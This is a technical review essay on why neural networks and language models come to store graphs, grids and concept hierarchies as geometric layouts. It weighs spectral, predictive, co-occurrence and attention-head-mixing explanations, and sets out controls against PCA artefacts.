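The nodes of the four-node path can be given any four perpendicular vectors of length one. W then has six terms, one for each direction of each edge. To look up the neighbours of node 2, the network multiplies W by Φ(2). The result is Φ(1) + Φ(3), because only terms for node 2's edges are nonzero. Its inner product is 1 with Φ(1) and Φ(3) and 0 with Φ(2) and Φ(4), so these scores identify exactly the neighbours of node 2. With a different W, the same four vectors could store any other graph on four nodes. Every pair of vectors is equally far apart and PCA finds equal variance in every direction, so the geometry of the vectors does not reflect the path.

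For a geometric version, take the two eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix that have positive eigenvalues, and scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue. This puts the four nodes at (0.47, 0.47), (0.77, 0.29), (0.77, −0.29) and (0.47, −0.47), which gives these scores:

| Pair of nodes | Lookup score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two steps apart | 0 | 0.22 |
| Three steps apart | 0 | 0 |
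| A node with itself | 0 | 0.45 at the ends, 0.67 in the middle |

Both methods rank a node's neighbours above all other nodes. The geometric scores also distinguish nodes two steps apart from nodes three steps apart, although an edge list does not include those distances. The weakness of the geometric scores is in the last row, where a middle node scores higher with itself than with its neighbours.

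### What networks learn from a list of edges

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of model on four small graphs: a 4×4 grid, a ring of 15 nodes, a star of four short paths, and an irregular graph in two pieces. The training data were only edges, written as two-token sequences in both directions. A one-layer Transformer, a Mamba model (which replaces attention with a running state) and a linear network with one trainable matrix in the middle each have a layer between the node vectors and the output scores, where a lookup table could form. The fourth model follows Node2Vec, a method that gives large inner products to the vectors of nodes that appear together. It uses one set of node vectors for both input and output, so it has no place for a lookup table.

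All four models arranged the nodes in a way that reflected the graph. On the ring, the similarity between two Transformer node vectors fell gradually with distance and was lowest near the opposite side. Large graphs gave a similar result. In a star with thousands of paths, the vector for a path's last node was closer to the vector for the first node of its own path than to those for the first nodes of other paths. These large graphs were mainly for a path-finding task, but the clustering also appeared when the training data contained only edges.

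The networks could have used a lookup instead. When the researchers froze the node vectors at random values, so that only the middle matrix W could learn, the wide linear network fitted every edge in two steps of gradient descent. This is fast because the first step almost produces a lookup. If training only increases the total score of the edges and W starts at zero, the first step sets W to a multiple of the sum that defines the lookup. With trainable node vectors, the geometry took roughly 100 to 200 steps to appear.

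Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that networks learn a geometry because it is easier to find than a lookup. They say that models typically store the data associatively first and geometrically later, but the two-step result comes from a separate run with frozen vectors. That run shows that a lookup is easy to reach, but it doesn't show that the network with trainable vectors passed through one. They also reject the explanation that a geometry is more compact. Sparse graphs such as rings have about as many edges as nodes, and they calculate that a lookup on such graphs needs at most about twice as many bits, or twice the squared weight, as a geometry. They call the remaining question the memorization puzzle.

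Whether a network stores a graph geometrically or associatively can depend on training settings unrelated to the graph. On the 15-node ring, the linear network usually started with node-vector entries that had a standard deviation of 0.02, and it learned a geometry even without weight decay. When the entries started fifty times larger and the learning rate was low, the node vectors stayed nearly perpendicular and the network stored the ring associatively. A higher learning rate, strong weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) made the result more geometric again.

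### A plot can make a local code look global

A ring-shaped plot is weak evidence that a network stores a graph using its Laplacian eigenvectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe a code in which each node of a path shares one coordinate with the next, as in (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Neighbours overlap and all other pairs are perpendicular, so the vectors contain no information about longer distances. They warn that a three-dimensional plot can still show a global shape, because the plotting method may add it.

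The Gram matrix of these vectors is 2I + A, where A is the adjacency matrix, so it has the same eigenvectors as A. If we close the path into a ring of 15 nodes, the first two PCs form a perfect circle and match the Laplacian eigenvectors with a cosine of 1. But they hold only 29% of the variance, about twice the 14% they would hold if the variance were spread equally over all fourteen directions. The leading PCs can therefore agree perfectly with the spectral account even when the vectors store nothing beyond the edges. The share of variance in those PCs distinguishes such vectors from a spectral embedding.

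Noroozizadeh and colleagues measure this directly by comparing the size of the node vectors along each eigenvector with the eigenvalues. They also compute a "geometric margin" for the linear network. To do this, they express the middle matrix in the principal directions of the node vectors and keep only its diagonal, which removes any lookup that links different directions. They then measure how far each node's lowest-scoring neighbour outscores its highest-scoring non-neighbour. The margin was 7.87 for the unregularized ring that looked geometric and −0.75 for the one that looked associative. A positive margin shows that the node vectors carry the graph, but a negative one does not rule this out, because a different set of diagonal values might have fitted the edges.

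The Node2Vec-style model had the cleanest layouts, and the Transformer's were similar but messier. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the Transformer has the same preference for leading eigenvectors, mixed with some associative memory. They leave open how much of a graph a deep network stores in each form. The conjecture is plausible, since the Node2Vec-style model cannot form an associative lookup. But that model also can't represent negative eigenvalues, which create disorder of their own, as we'll see below, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The plotting methods also differed. The Node2Vec plots show the top eigenvectors, while the others use UMAP, a nonlinear technique for drawing points in few dimensions.

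### Why a wide two-layer model keeps only a few eigenvectors

Most earlier theories explain why such models favour the leading eigenvectors with a constraint, such as too few dimensions, a penalty on large weights or early stopping. Without these constraints, a two-layer model trained with a squared-error loss would eventually learn the remaining eigenvectors too. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the constraints. They gave the Node2Vec-style model 100 dimensions, many more than there were nodes, and trained it with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. The model still used only two dimensions for the ring and the grid.

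If the rows of V are the node vectors, training changes them according to V̇ = ηCV, where η is the learning rate and C is an n-by-n matrix that changes over time. The gradient gives C = D + Dᵀ, where D is the table of observed pair frequencies minus the table of predicted ones. The node vectors grow along eigenvectors of C with positive eigenvalues, shrink along those with negative eigenvalues, and stop changing along those with eigenvalue zero. In the experiments, the leading graph eigenvectors grew until C no longer affected them, and the others faded from V. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this process self-stabilizing and give an informal explanation with a partial proof.

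For the 15-node ring, we can calculate where training ends. If the nodes lie on a circle, the score of two nodes is κ times the cosine of the angle between them, where κ is the squared radius. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Neighbours are 24 degrees apart, so the average cosine between a node and the one that follows it in the data is 0.914. The circle grows until the model's predictions have the same average cosine, at κ ≈ 6.1.

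For the next wave, which goes around the ring twice, the average cosine of twice the angle is 0.669 in the data and 0.699 in the predictions. C is therefore negative, and any trace of this wave in the vectors shrinks. For the wave that goes around three times, the averages are 0.309 and 0.452, and C is negative for all the shorter waves too. The predictions contain more of these waves than the data does, even though the vectors contain none, because the exponential of a single wave also contains shorter waves.

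This means that no arrangement of the 15 vectors, in any number of dimensions, has a lower loss than the circle. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the table of inner products, so a point where no small change lowers the loss is a global minimum. On the ring, the two-dimensional result therefore follows from the loss and the shared table of vectors, without relying on a bias of gradient descent toward simple solutions. The spectral account also has a mechanism here, because the graph affects training through the pair frequencies, and training produces the circle.

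This calculation depends on the ring's symmetry. For other graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open what the model converges to, under what conditions and how quickly. They describe the result sometimes as eigenvectors of the Laplacian and sometimes as a factorization of the adjacency matrix. The two coincide on a ring, so this case doesn't distinguish them. A two-layer analysis also doesn't explain why a deeper network that could use a lookup learns a geometry instead.

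### Zigzags and the cost of scoring a node with itself

With the circle at κ ≈ 6.1, the model assigns a probability of 40% to repeating the current node, which never happens in the training data, and only 24% to each neighbour. Its loss is 1.43, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each neighbour 50%. The cause is the problem in the last row of the table. A node's score with itself is the squared length of its vector, which is large whenever the vectors are long enough to separate neighbours from distant nodes.

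Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues correct this. On the four-node path, they subtract 0.45 or 0.67 from each node's score with itself, leaving zero, and add 0.50 to the score of every edge. But they alternate in sign between neighbours, so along these directions adjacent nodes are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw this alternating pattern in models with a middle layer and in a Transformer with separate tables for input and output vectors. The Node2Vec-style model uses a single table for both, so it can't produce this pattern.

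The 15-node ring shows why zigzags can become prominent. The circle's two patterns have an adjacency eigenvalue of 1.83, while the two roughest patterns, the zigzags, have −1.96. Models with separate input and output tables rank patterns by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, so they put the zigzags first. Adding an edge from every node to itself raises all eigenvalues by 1, to 2.83 for the circle and −0.96 for the zigzags, which puts the circle well ahead. When the researchers added self-edges to the training data for the linear network, its zigzags mostly disappeared.

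The tie is exact on bipartite graphs, such as paths and square grids, whose nodes divide into two groups with edges only between the groups. Flipping the signs of a smooth adjacency eigenvector in one group gives a zigzag eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the same size but the opposite sign. If the two get equal variance, PCA can return any mixture of them. On the four-node path, the sum of the smoothest eigenvector and its zigzag partner is nonzero only at nodes 1 and 3, and their difference is nonzero only at nodes 2 and 4. A PC plot could therefore place half the nodes along each axis and hide the path.

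Zigzags complicate the spectral account but don't contradict every version of it. They come from the graph eigenvectors with the largest Laplacian eigenvalues, which the spectral embedding includes last. Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat zigzags as a separate, "bipartite" kind of geometric memory. They explain why models learn zigzags but don't know whether zigzags help with any kind of reasoning.

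### When predictions set the distances

In a second alternative to the spectral account, the network still represents nodes geometrically, but their positions depend on the probabilities of what comes next. Two linked nodes may then be far apart if they lead to different continuations.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tests this with a walker that starts at the centre of a square grid and has to reach a fixed cell after exactly 20 steps. The input tokens are the moves left, right, up and down, and no token identifies a cell. Small Transformers with one or two layers learn to predict the next move from up to seven earlier ones. The rest of the walk can be predicted from just the walker's position and the number of steps taken.

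If the target is the starting cell, the probability of a move depends on the position (x, y) relative to the target and on the number of steps left, τ:

¼ (1 ± (x + y)/τ) (1 ± (x − y)/τ)

Each sign is plus if the move lowers the quantity in its bracket and minus if the move raises it. The walker alternates between the two colours of a chessboard, so two neighbouring cells are never both possible positions at the same step, and we compare neighbours at successive steps instead. On the target with 14 steps left, each of the four moves has a probability of 25%. One cell to the right with 13 steps left, the probability of moving left is 29%, so the predictions for the two cells are almost the same. On the target with 2 steps left, all four moves are again equally likely, but one cell to the right with 1 step left, the walker has to move left. The same two neighbours now have very different predictions,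 although the grid hasn't changed.

The end of the walk lies outside the moves that the networks saw in training, but a variant with obstacles gives a sharp contrast within that range. With obstacles at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0), a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can move only up or down, with equal probability. These three cells must therefore have the same output scores, although the outer two are four columns apart. The cell (2, 1), directly above (2, 0), has all four moves open, so its output scores are very different. An embedding based on grid adjacency would still put (2, 0) next to (2, 1).

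The Transformers have this geometry only in some layers. Near the output, the activations follow the next-move probabilities. Immediately after the first attention layer, they mostly follow x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of moves so far. These three numbers account for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations. The representation here is nearly the same for walkers with different targets. On a similarity score where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, the well-trained variants reached 0.95 to 0.97. After the next stage, each network's representation became more specific to its own task.

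The first attention layer builds these coordinates by averaging the vectors of earlier moves with almost equal weight. The vectors are arranged like the points of a compass, with opposite moves on opposite sides, so their average is proportional to the walker's displacement divided by t. A cell's position on this map therefore changes with time. For example, a walker at (1, 0) after one move and one at (2, 0) after two have the same x/t, and only the time distinguishes them. At any one step, though, the possible cells lie on an evenly spaced lattice, so the map could pass the usual eigenvector test, as an evenly spaced grid does, even though the network never used adjacency.

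Recurrent networks, which process the moves one at a time, predicted equally well but mixed these coordinates with other information. So optimal prediction alone doesn't determine the geometry of the hidden layers.

The experiment shows that a network can hold a map at one layer and a prediction-based geometry at another, but it doesn't explain Park and colleagues' grid. Their tokens were the nodes, with no compass directions to average, and their random walk had no target or deadline. Each prediction depended only on the current word and its neighbours.

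### Hierarchies as perpendicular directions

A third description covers concepts that form a tree, such as animal, bird and owl. Kiho Park (not the Park of the grid experiment), Victor Veitch and co-workers proposed that a child's vector equals its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement, so the difference between bird and animal should be perpendicular to animal. They reasoned that moving a representation from bird to fish should change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. They also reported that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. They tested this on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a model with 2,048 dimensions, after whitening them (rescaling the space so that the vectors have equal variance in every direction).

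Critics object that high-dimensional vectors have these properties anyway. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02, and whitening removes the large shared directions that would make word vectors more alike. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. For a parent category with nine words, the squared length of its vector is 1/9, and so is its inner product with the vector of any subgroup of those words. The difference between the subgroup's vector and the parent's is therefore exactly perpendicular to the parent's, whatever the words mean.

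Simplices are even easier to obtain. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron, so the centres of a few random categories will almost always form a simplex. If the vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the simplex is regular. Critics repeated the analysis with categories of unrelated words, and with untrained random vectors, and got the same kinds of pictures.

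Nava and Wyart instead assume that M* falls with distance on the WordNet tree. On English Wikipedia, the average of M* at tree distance d is close to 1.967·exp(−1.235d). They then derive the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix for a balanced binary tree. A pattern that is positive on one branch and negative on its sibling has no effect on nodes outside the two branches, because every outside node is equally far from both and the contributions cancel. The matrix therefore doesn't mix patterns from different splits. A larger branch has all the patterns of a smaller one and some more, so the eigenvalue of its strongest split is at least as large, which orders the splits from broad to fine.

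Their fitted formula gives the spectrum for the seven-word organism tree. The largest eigenvalue, 3.47, belongs to a pattern with the same sign for every word. The split between plants and animals is next, at 2.71. The two finer splits share an eigenvalue of 1.80, and a pattern that depends only on a word's depth in the tree has an eigenvalue of 1.73. Because 1.80 and 1.73 are so close, noise could easily mix the depth pattern with the finer splits, while the broad split should be much more stable.

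This account is closely related to the Laplacian one: the finer splits are the same in both, and the two versions of the plant–animal split have a cosine of 0.98 on this tree. The Laplacian puts "flower" and "tree" further from the centre than "plant", while the co-occurrence matrix does the reverse. In this account, hierarchical geometry is also a spectral embedding, but of word statistics instead of an unweighted tree.

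To test the theory, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 words with one clear meaning and sampled up to 5,000 balanced 15-word trees under each eligible root. For both word2vec-style vectors and whitened Gemma 2B unembeddings, the leading eigenspaces matched the theory better than when the words were shuffled. This held for organisms, for cognition, and for all eligible roots together. Nava and Wyart report similar conclusions for Gemma without whitening. The word2vec result is less surprising because they computed those vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M*, so it mainly confirms that distance in WordNet predicts co-occurrence. Gemma is a more independent test because its training never factorized M*.

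They also repeated the older perpendicularity test. In both Gemma and vectors built only from their fitted formula, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference clustered near zero. When they gave each child a random parent, the cosines moved far from zero. This comparison doesn't answer the critics, because it detects whether one set of words contains the other. Even with the perpendicular, meaningless vectors, a child category of three words gives a cosine of 0 when its parent is a group of nine that includes them, and −0.5 when the nine are unrelated words. A better control would keep the nesting and fill the categories with random words.

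The eigenspace comparison is harder to explain by chance, because perpendicular random vectors have equal variance in all directions and would not be expected to separate plants from animals first. The co-occurrence theory also gives a simple explanation for perpendicularity. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors and is equally similar to each child, its inner product with each child equals its own squared length, so the difference between each child and the parent is perpendicular to the parent. This symmetry is exact in balanced trees but only approximate in real ones. If a parent has three or more interchangeable children, the same symmetry puts them at equal distances from each other, so they form a regular simplex.

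Nava and Wyart's account therefore includes the geometric part of the older description and adds an order, from broad distinctions to fine ones, that perpendicularity alone doesn't predict. It leaves open the functional claim that moving along one of these directions changes only the intended concept. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results show that word statistics are enough to produce the pattern in simple embeddings. For Gemma, they show a close match, but nobody has retrained the model on altered co-occurrences to see whether its hierarchy changes too.

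## Can the same shapes arise from averaging or smoothness alone?

In a random walk on a graph, the word before the current one is always one of its neighbours. A model that copies part of each word's vector into the next position therefore mixes the vectors of neighbours, even if no part of it represents the graph as a whole. One round of this mixing turns random vectors into a grid-shaped plot, and ordinary language models contain attention heads that copy this way. PCA can also mislead, because it returns wave-shaped components from almost any data that vary smoothly.

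### How a model copies a repeated pair

Much of the change in a Transformer's vectors from layer to layer comes from attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of their vectors, applies a fixed linear map, and adds the result to the current vector.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads that work together to complete repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, they raise the probability of B. A previous-token head first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of B also records that A came before. When A occurs again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position of B because it records A as the previous token, and copies B into the prediction. This works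 for any A and B, so the model needs no stored table of word pairs.

To check that a head does this, Olsson and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. Meaning and familiar phrases can't help with random tokens, so a head that still predicts the repeat must be using the earlier occurrence. They found that induction heads appear in a narrow window early in training, when models also become much better at using their context. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this process in a simplified two-layer Transformer and found that movement along only three directions in weight space accounts for it.

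*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post in the ICLR blog track, argues that the two kinds of head together, which it calls an induction circuit, can solve the grid task. If "bird" once followed "apple", the two are neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid prediction after "apple". After 1,400 tokens on the 4×4 grid, the walk has taken each of the 48 possible steps (24 edges, two directions) about 29 times. A model that combines what followed each earlier occurrence of the current word can give probability to every neighbour without any map of the grid.

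### Removing the heads

Arditi tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Park and colleagues' 16 words and 1,400-token walks. Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads twice on repeated random sequences, once by how much they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and once by how much they attend to the previous token. Arditi then zeroed the outputs of the top heads in each list and averaged the accuracy over 16 walks, one from each node. For comparison, Arditi zeroed random sets of 32 heads that were in neither list's top 32.

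| Heads set to zero | Approximate accuracy at the end of the context | Grid in the first two PCs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not shown |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.20, so removing the previous-token heads takes away most of what the model learns from the context. Accuracy also stops improving with more context when these heads are removed, whereas it keeps rising slowly without the induction heads.

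Removing the previous-token heads lowers accuracy, which fits both explanations of the task. It breaks the copying circuit, because induction heads need the information that previous-token heads supply. But it also removes the grid, and accuracy would also fall if the predictions depended on the grid. Removing the induction heads is more informative, because accuracy falls by more than half while the grid remains. The grid in the first two PCs is therefore not enough for good predictions, though it may still contribute to them.

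The ablations also leave part of the accuracy curve unexplained, since Arditi doesn't derive the slow and then fast rise that Park and colleagues' copying models failed to fit. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with three other model sizes and new words in each of 200 trials. It marks the context length at which copying a previously seen successor becomes possible, but notes that this length is not an upper limit on graph learning.

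### One round of mixing

Arditi explains the geometry with a small model that involves no training or prediction. Each of the 16 words gets a random vector with 4,096 entries. PCA of these vectors shows no grid. After Arditi adds the average of each word's neighbours' vectors to that word's vector, PCA shows a clear 4×4 grid.

If the rows of E are the random vectors, and P is the table of step probabilities of the random walk, the mixed vectors are the rows of (I + P)E. Their Gram matrix is

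(I + P) E Eᵀ (I + P)ᵀ

Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular and have almost the same length, so E Eᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity. The Gram matrix is therefore close to a multiple of (I + P)(I + P)ᵀ, which depends only on the graph. After we remove the mean, its eigenvectors give the words' coordinates along the PCs.

On a ring, P averages a node's two neighbours, so it multiplies a wave with angle θ per step by cos θ. The variance of the mixed vectors along that wave is proportional to (1 + cos θ)². On a ring of 16 nodes, the two slowest waves have θ = 22.5 degrees, which gives 3.70 each. The total over all 15 nonconstant patterns is 20, so the first two PCs hold 7.40/20, or 37% of the variance. Without mixing, every pattern has the same variance, so any two directions hold 2/15, or 13%. The leading PCs are exactly the Laplacian eigenvectors, although the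 process does not minimise an energy.

If the vectors held only the average of the neighbours, the variance along a wave would be cos²θ. The alternating pattern, which changes sign at every step, would come first because cos² 180° = 1. Adding the word's own vector reduces that pattern's variance to (1 − 1)² = 0.

On the grid, nodes have different numbers of neighbours, so P is not symmetric and the PCs only resemble the eigenvectors of the random walk. The first two PCs again hold about 37% of the variance, and each has a cosine of 0.99 with the matching Laplacian eigenvector. Park and colleagues measured cosines of 0.95 in the real model, which is no higher than one step of averaging would give.

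The small model also predicts that individual activations depend on the previous word. Arditi projected the vectors from the last 200 positions of a walk onto the first two PCs. When "math" follows "plane", for example, the vector tends to lie between the average positions of the two words. We wouldn't expect this if the model placed each word at one fixed point.

### What the small model leaves out

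A real attention head can copy only part of the previous word's vector because, as Arditi points out, its linear map has low rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head can copy at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. If it copied those 128 at full strength and ignored the rest, the first two PCs of the 16-node ring would hold about 14% of the variance instead of 13%. The chance overlaps between the random vectors would hide such a small difference. To produce the grid, several heads would have to act together, or the heads would have to amplify what they copy.

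For the layout to be smooth, the copied part must also overlap with the word's own direction. If a head writes the previous word into unrelated dimensions, the Gram matrix becomes roughly I + PPᵀ, and the alternating pattern comes first on a ring because words two steps apart share a neighbour, while adjacent words on a long ring share none. We would therefore have to measure a previous-token head's linear map to know whether it produces a smooth layout.

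Arditi's other main concern is that previous-token heads work from the beginning of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many hundreds of tokens. A noisier average early on can't explain the delay, because researchers average over a fixed-length window. With 200 positions, each word occurs about 12 times whether the window ends at token 300 or token 1,400. Plain mixing should therefore produce roughly the same picture at both points, so some part of the process must grow stronger as the context gets longer.

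The evidence also comes from a single task that copying can solve. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses a variation in which the walk moves over hidden parent nodes and the model receives only a randomly chosen child word of each parent. With four words per node, for instance, a step between two nodes could appear as any of 16 word pairs, so exact repeats would be rarer and copying harder. Copying would still work once a word had appeared before, because the word that followed it earlier also belongs to a neighbouring node. Mixing would still give the words of one node similar vectors, because they share the same neighbours.

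### Convergence over context and layers

Yang and colleagues give a theory in which context length matters. They don't derive the attention weights from the model's vectors. Instead, they assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four types, which send weight to

- earlier occurrences of the same word,
- earlier occurrences of its graph neighbours,
- all earlier words,
- the first token of the text.

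Within each type, the weight on a word must be proportional to how often that word has appeared, with an error that shrinks as the context grows. Attention must also not concentrate too much on early tokens.

Under these assumptions, as the context grows, the vector at position k converges to a fixed vector that depends only on the word, with an error of order 1/√k. Each layer then combines a word's fixed vector with a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. Attention to all words, or to the first token, adds the same vector to every word, and PCA removes it.

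The convergence over layers follows from repeating this step. If a layer puts weight ρ_A on the word itself and ρ_B on its neighbours, it multiplies a pattern with random-walk eigenvalue λ by ρ_A + ρ_Bλ. Smooth patterns have λ close to 1 and shrink the least. On the 16-node ring with both weights equal to 0.5, one layer multiplies the slowest pair of waves by 0.96 and the next pair by 0.85. After 32 layers, the ratio of the second pair's size to the first's has fallen to about 2% of its original value. Real Transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which raises the factor by 1, so the ratio falls only to about 16%. Yang and colleagues note that this residual connection slows the convergence.

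Under their theorem, the patterns outside a chosen leading group vanish relative to those inside it as the context and then the number of layers go to infinity. This low-frequency bias requires a gap between the eigenvalues of the two groups, and the nonlinear steps between attention layers must not stretch rough patterns enough to cancel that gap. On a square grid, it also requires some weight on the word itself. The grid is bipartite, so its zigzag pattern has λ = −1, and with attention to neighbours alone this pattern would change sign at each layer but never shrink. The residual connection therefore helps here, even though it slows the process.

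The theory explains why energy falls without reaching zero. When Yang and colleagues rescaled the vectors to the same total size at each layer, the overall energy fell, but the energy along the two smoothest patterns rose. The vectors were losing their rough parts and keeping their smooth ones. They also inserted a random jump into the walk at 1% of steps. Once the context was long enough, the model's predictions contained no steps between unlinked words. Yang and colleagues had predicted this robustness, but simply copying earlier steps would also produce it. After 1,400 tokens, a real step has occurred about 29 times, while a particular false step has usually occurred once or not at all.

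### Which neighbours get more weight?

Attention goes to neighbours in proportion to how often they appear, so the theory reweights the original graph, multiplying each edge weight by the visit frequencies of its two nodes. A random walk on the 4×4 grid visits a corner, a side node and an inner node in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. A side node has one neighbour of each kind, so they get 22%, 33% and 44% of its neighbour weight.

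Previous-token heads would give those neighbours a third each, because a long random walk crosses every edge equally often in both directions. Induction heads would too, since they attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences. The two accounts therefore predict grids with different distortions. The table gives the horizontal coordinates of four nodes in the upper right quarter of the grid, scaled so that the largest is 1.

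| Process | Corner | Right side | Top side | Inner node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized Laplacian | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One round of previous-token mixing | 0.80 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Yang and colleagues' theorem | 0.95 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the pinched edges of Park and colleagues' plot to the reweighting, but under their theorem the corners move in by only 5%, less than after a single round of mixing. They give their prediction as the eigenvectors of the normalized matrix M = D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), where W holds the reweighted edges and D their totals at each node. Those eigenvectors are much more distorted, with the corner at 0.63 and the inner node at 0.58. But the theorem applies to word vectors multiplied by the square root of each node's total weight, and dividing the eigenvectors by that square root gives the values in the table. Yang and colleagues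 judged the match with the model's PCs from plots, after a small rotation that the repeated eigenvalue permits, so they didn't measure which of these patterns fits best.

The assumptions about attention have only partial support. Yang and colleagues found that more than 72% of the attention weight in the real model goes to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. This total doesn't show how much goes to neighbours, and weight on the first token doesn't contribute to mixing. Even attention spread evenly over all earlier words would put about 28% on the same word or its neighbours on the 4×4 grid. A previous-token head also counts as attending to neighbours in this check, although it breaks the theory's rule about proportions by putting all its weight on one neighbour at a time. Arditi's experiments suggest that the grid depends on these heads.

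### A rival to the spectral account, or its mechanism?

Neighbour mixing is a spectral mechanism in the sense defined earlier. The graph's links determine which words follow each other, and so which vectors the heads mix. Repeated mixing leaves the smooth eigenvectors, so changing the graph changes the geometry. Yang and colleagues' theory therefore gives the spectral account a process that produces the geometry. Park and colleagues' energy theorem did not provide one.

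Averaging competes with the idea that the model infers the graph and then uses the resulting map to make predictions. The same averaging would happen in any text where related words appear next to each other, and the model may not use the result. *Belief or Circuitry?* proposes that copying and structure inference operate in parallel.

Park and colleagues' ring experiment can help test the mixing account because it used random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. If the pairs simply follow one another, a word's predecessor is a neighbour only when the word comes second in its pair, so the average mixing is half as strong. On their 10-node ring, one round of mixing would then put 44% of the variance in the first two PCs, compared with 60% for a continuous walk and 22% without mixing. A model that had inferred the ring's structure should show no difference between pairs and a continuous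 walk, as long as it learned the ring equally well from both.

Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* repeated the grid experiment in Llama-3.1-8B and tried several other graphs. The model also learned to predict neighbours on those graphs, and PCA recovered their layouts. One graph seemed to need three dimensions, so its two-dimensional plot looked like a projection.

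Ransome also compared the planes of the first two PCs across ten runs. The planes were very similar when the same words kept their places on the grid, but barely aligned when those words changed places. This is evidence against the model using a fixed set of directions to store positions on any grid. It agrees with the mixing account, in which the axes are combinations of the words' own vectors. In the simple model, moving the words at random gives planes about 1.3 apart on average on Ransome's scale, where two unrelated planes in 4,096 dimensions are about 1.41 apart.

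Next, Ransome removed a three-dimensional subspace that covers most of the variation in these planes. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing both the heads and the subspace lowered it to 20%, which is chance level. Ransome concludes that the geometry is only part of how these heads help the predictions.

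The result shows that this subspace matters, but the random subspace is a weak control. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the differences between the 16 words, whereas the removed subspace contains the largest ones. Deleting that subspace could hurt predictions by making the words harder to tell apart, even if their grid arrangement played no role. Removing later PCs of the same 16 words would be a fairer comparison. Ransome also misreports Arditi's result as showing that removing induction heads destroys the geometry, when only removing previous-token heads does.

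### Smooth data produce waves

Waves and horseshoes also appear in PCA plots in fields unrelated to language models. In the late 1970s, Cavalli-Sforza and co-workers began using PCA to summarise how human gene frequencies vary across continents. Their maps showed gradients and sinusoidal waves (Novembre and Stephens, 2008, *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*), and they interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient population expansions.

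Novembre and Stephens showed that similar gradients arise without any expansion when populations exchange genes only with others nearby. Genetic similarity then falls with distance, as association does between months, and PCA of such data gives sines and cosines. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post about their paper, adds that the result makes the maps a poor way to detect expansions but doesn't disprove that they happened. According to the review *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, later simulations that did include an expansion often gave gradients perpendicular to its direction, so a researcher who inferred the direction of a real migration from the gradient would often have been wrong.

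The effect seen with geography also appears in data ordered by time. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studied a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. Over the whole walk, the point's coordinate along the first PC follows half a cosine wave, its coordinate along the second follows a full wave, and so on. Plotting the first two against each other gives a smooth arch. In the limit of a long walk, the kth PC explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second.

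Let X hold the points of a random walk in its rows, in time order, and let B be the matrix that subtracts each point from the next, so that the rows of BX are the random steps. BᵀB is the Laplacian L of a path whose nodes are the time points, because each row of B contributes one edge. Since the steps are almost perpendicular and equally long, the Gram matrix of the centred points is approximately the inverse of L on the nonconstant patterns, up to scale. It has nearly the same eigenvectors as L, with each nonzero eigenvalue λ replaced by 1/λ. The PCs of a random walk therefore closely match the spectral embedding of a path, even though its steps point in random directions.

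Here too, a graph determines the shape, but that graph contains only the order of the steps. A horseshoe of historical years in a language model could arise the same way. It would appear if each year's vector were the previous year's vector plus an unrelated vector, so it wouldn't show that the model represents time as a line and uses it.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula suggests comparing the variance of each PC with that expected from a random walk, as a control. They did this for the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, during training. The plots and most of the variances looked almost identical to those of a random walk. But the first PC held more variance than expected, which they interpret as a steady drift in one direction. The arch alone couldn't have revealed that drift, because a random walk without drift also produces an arch.

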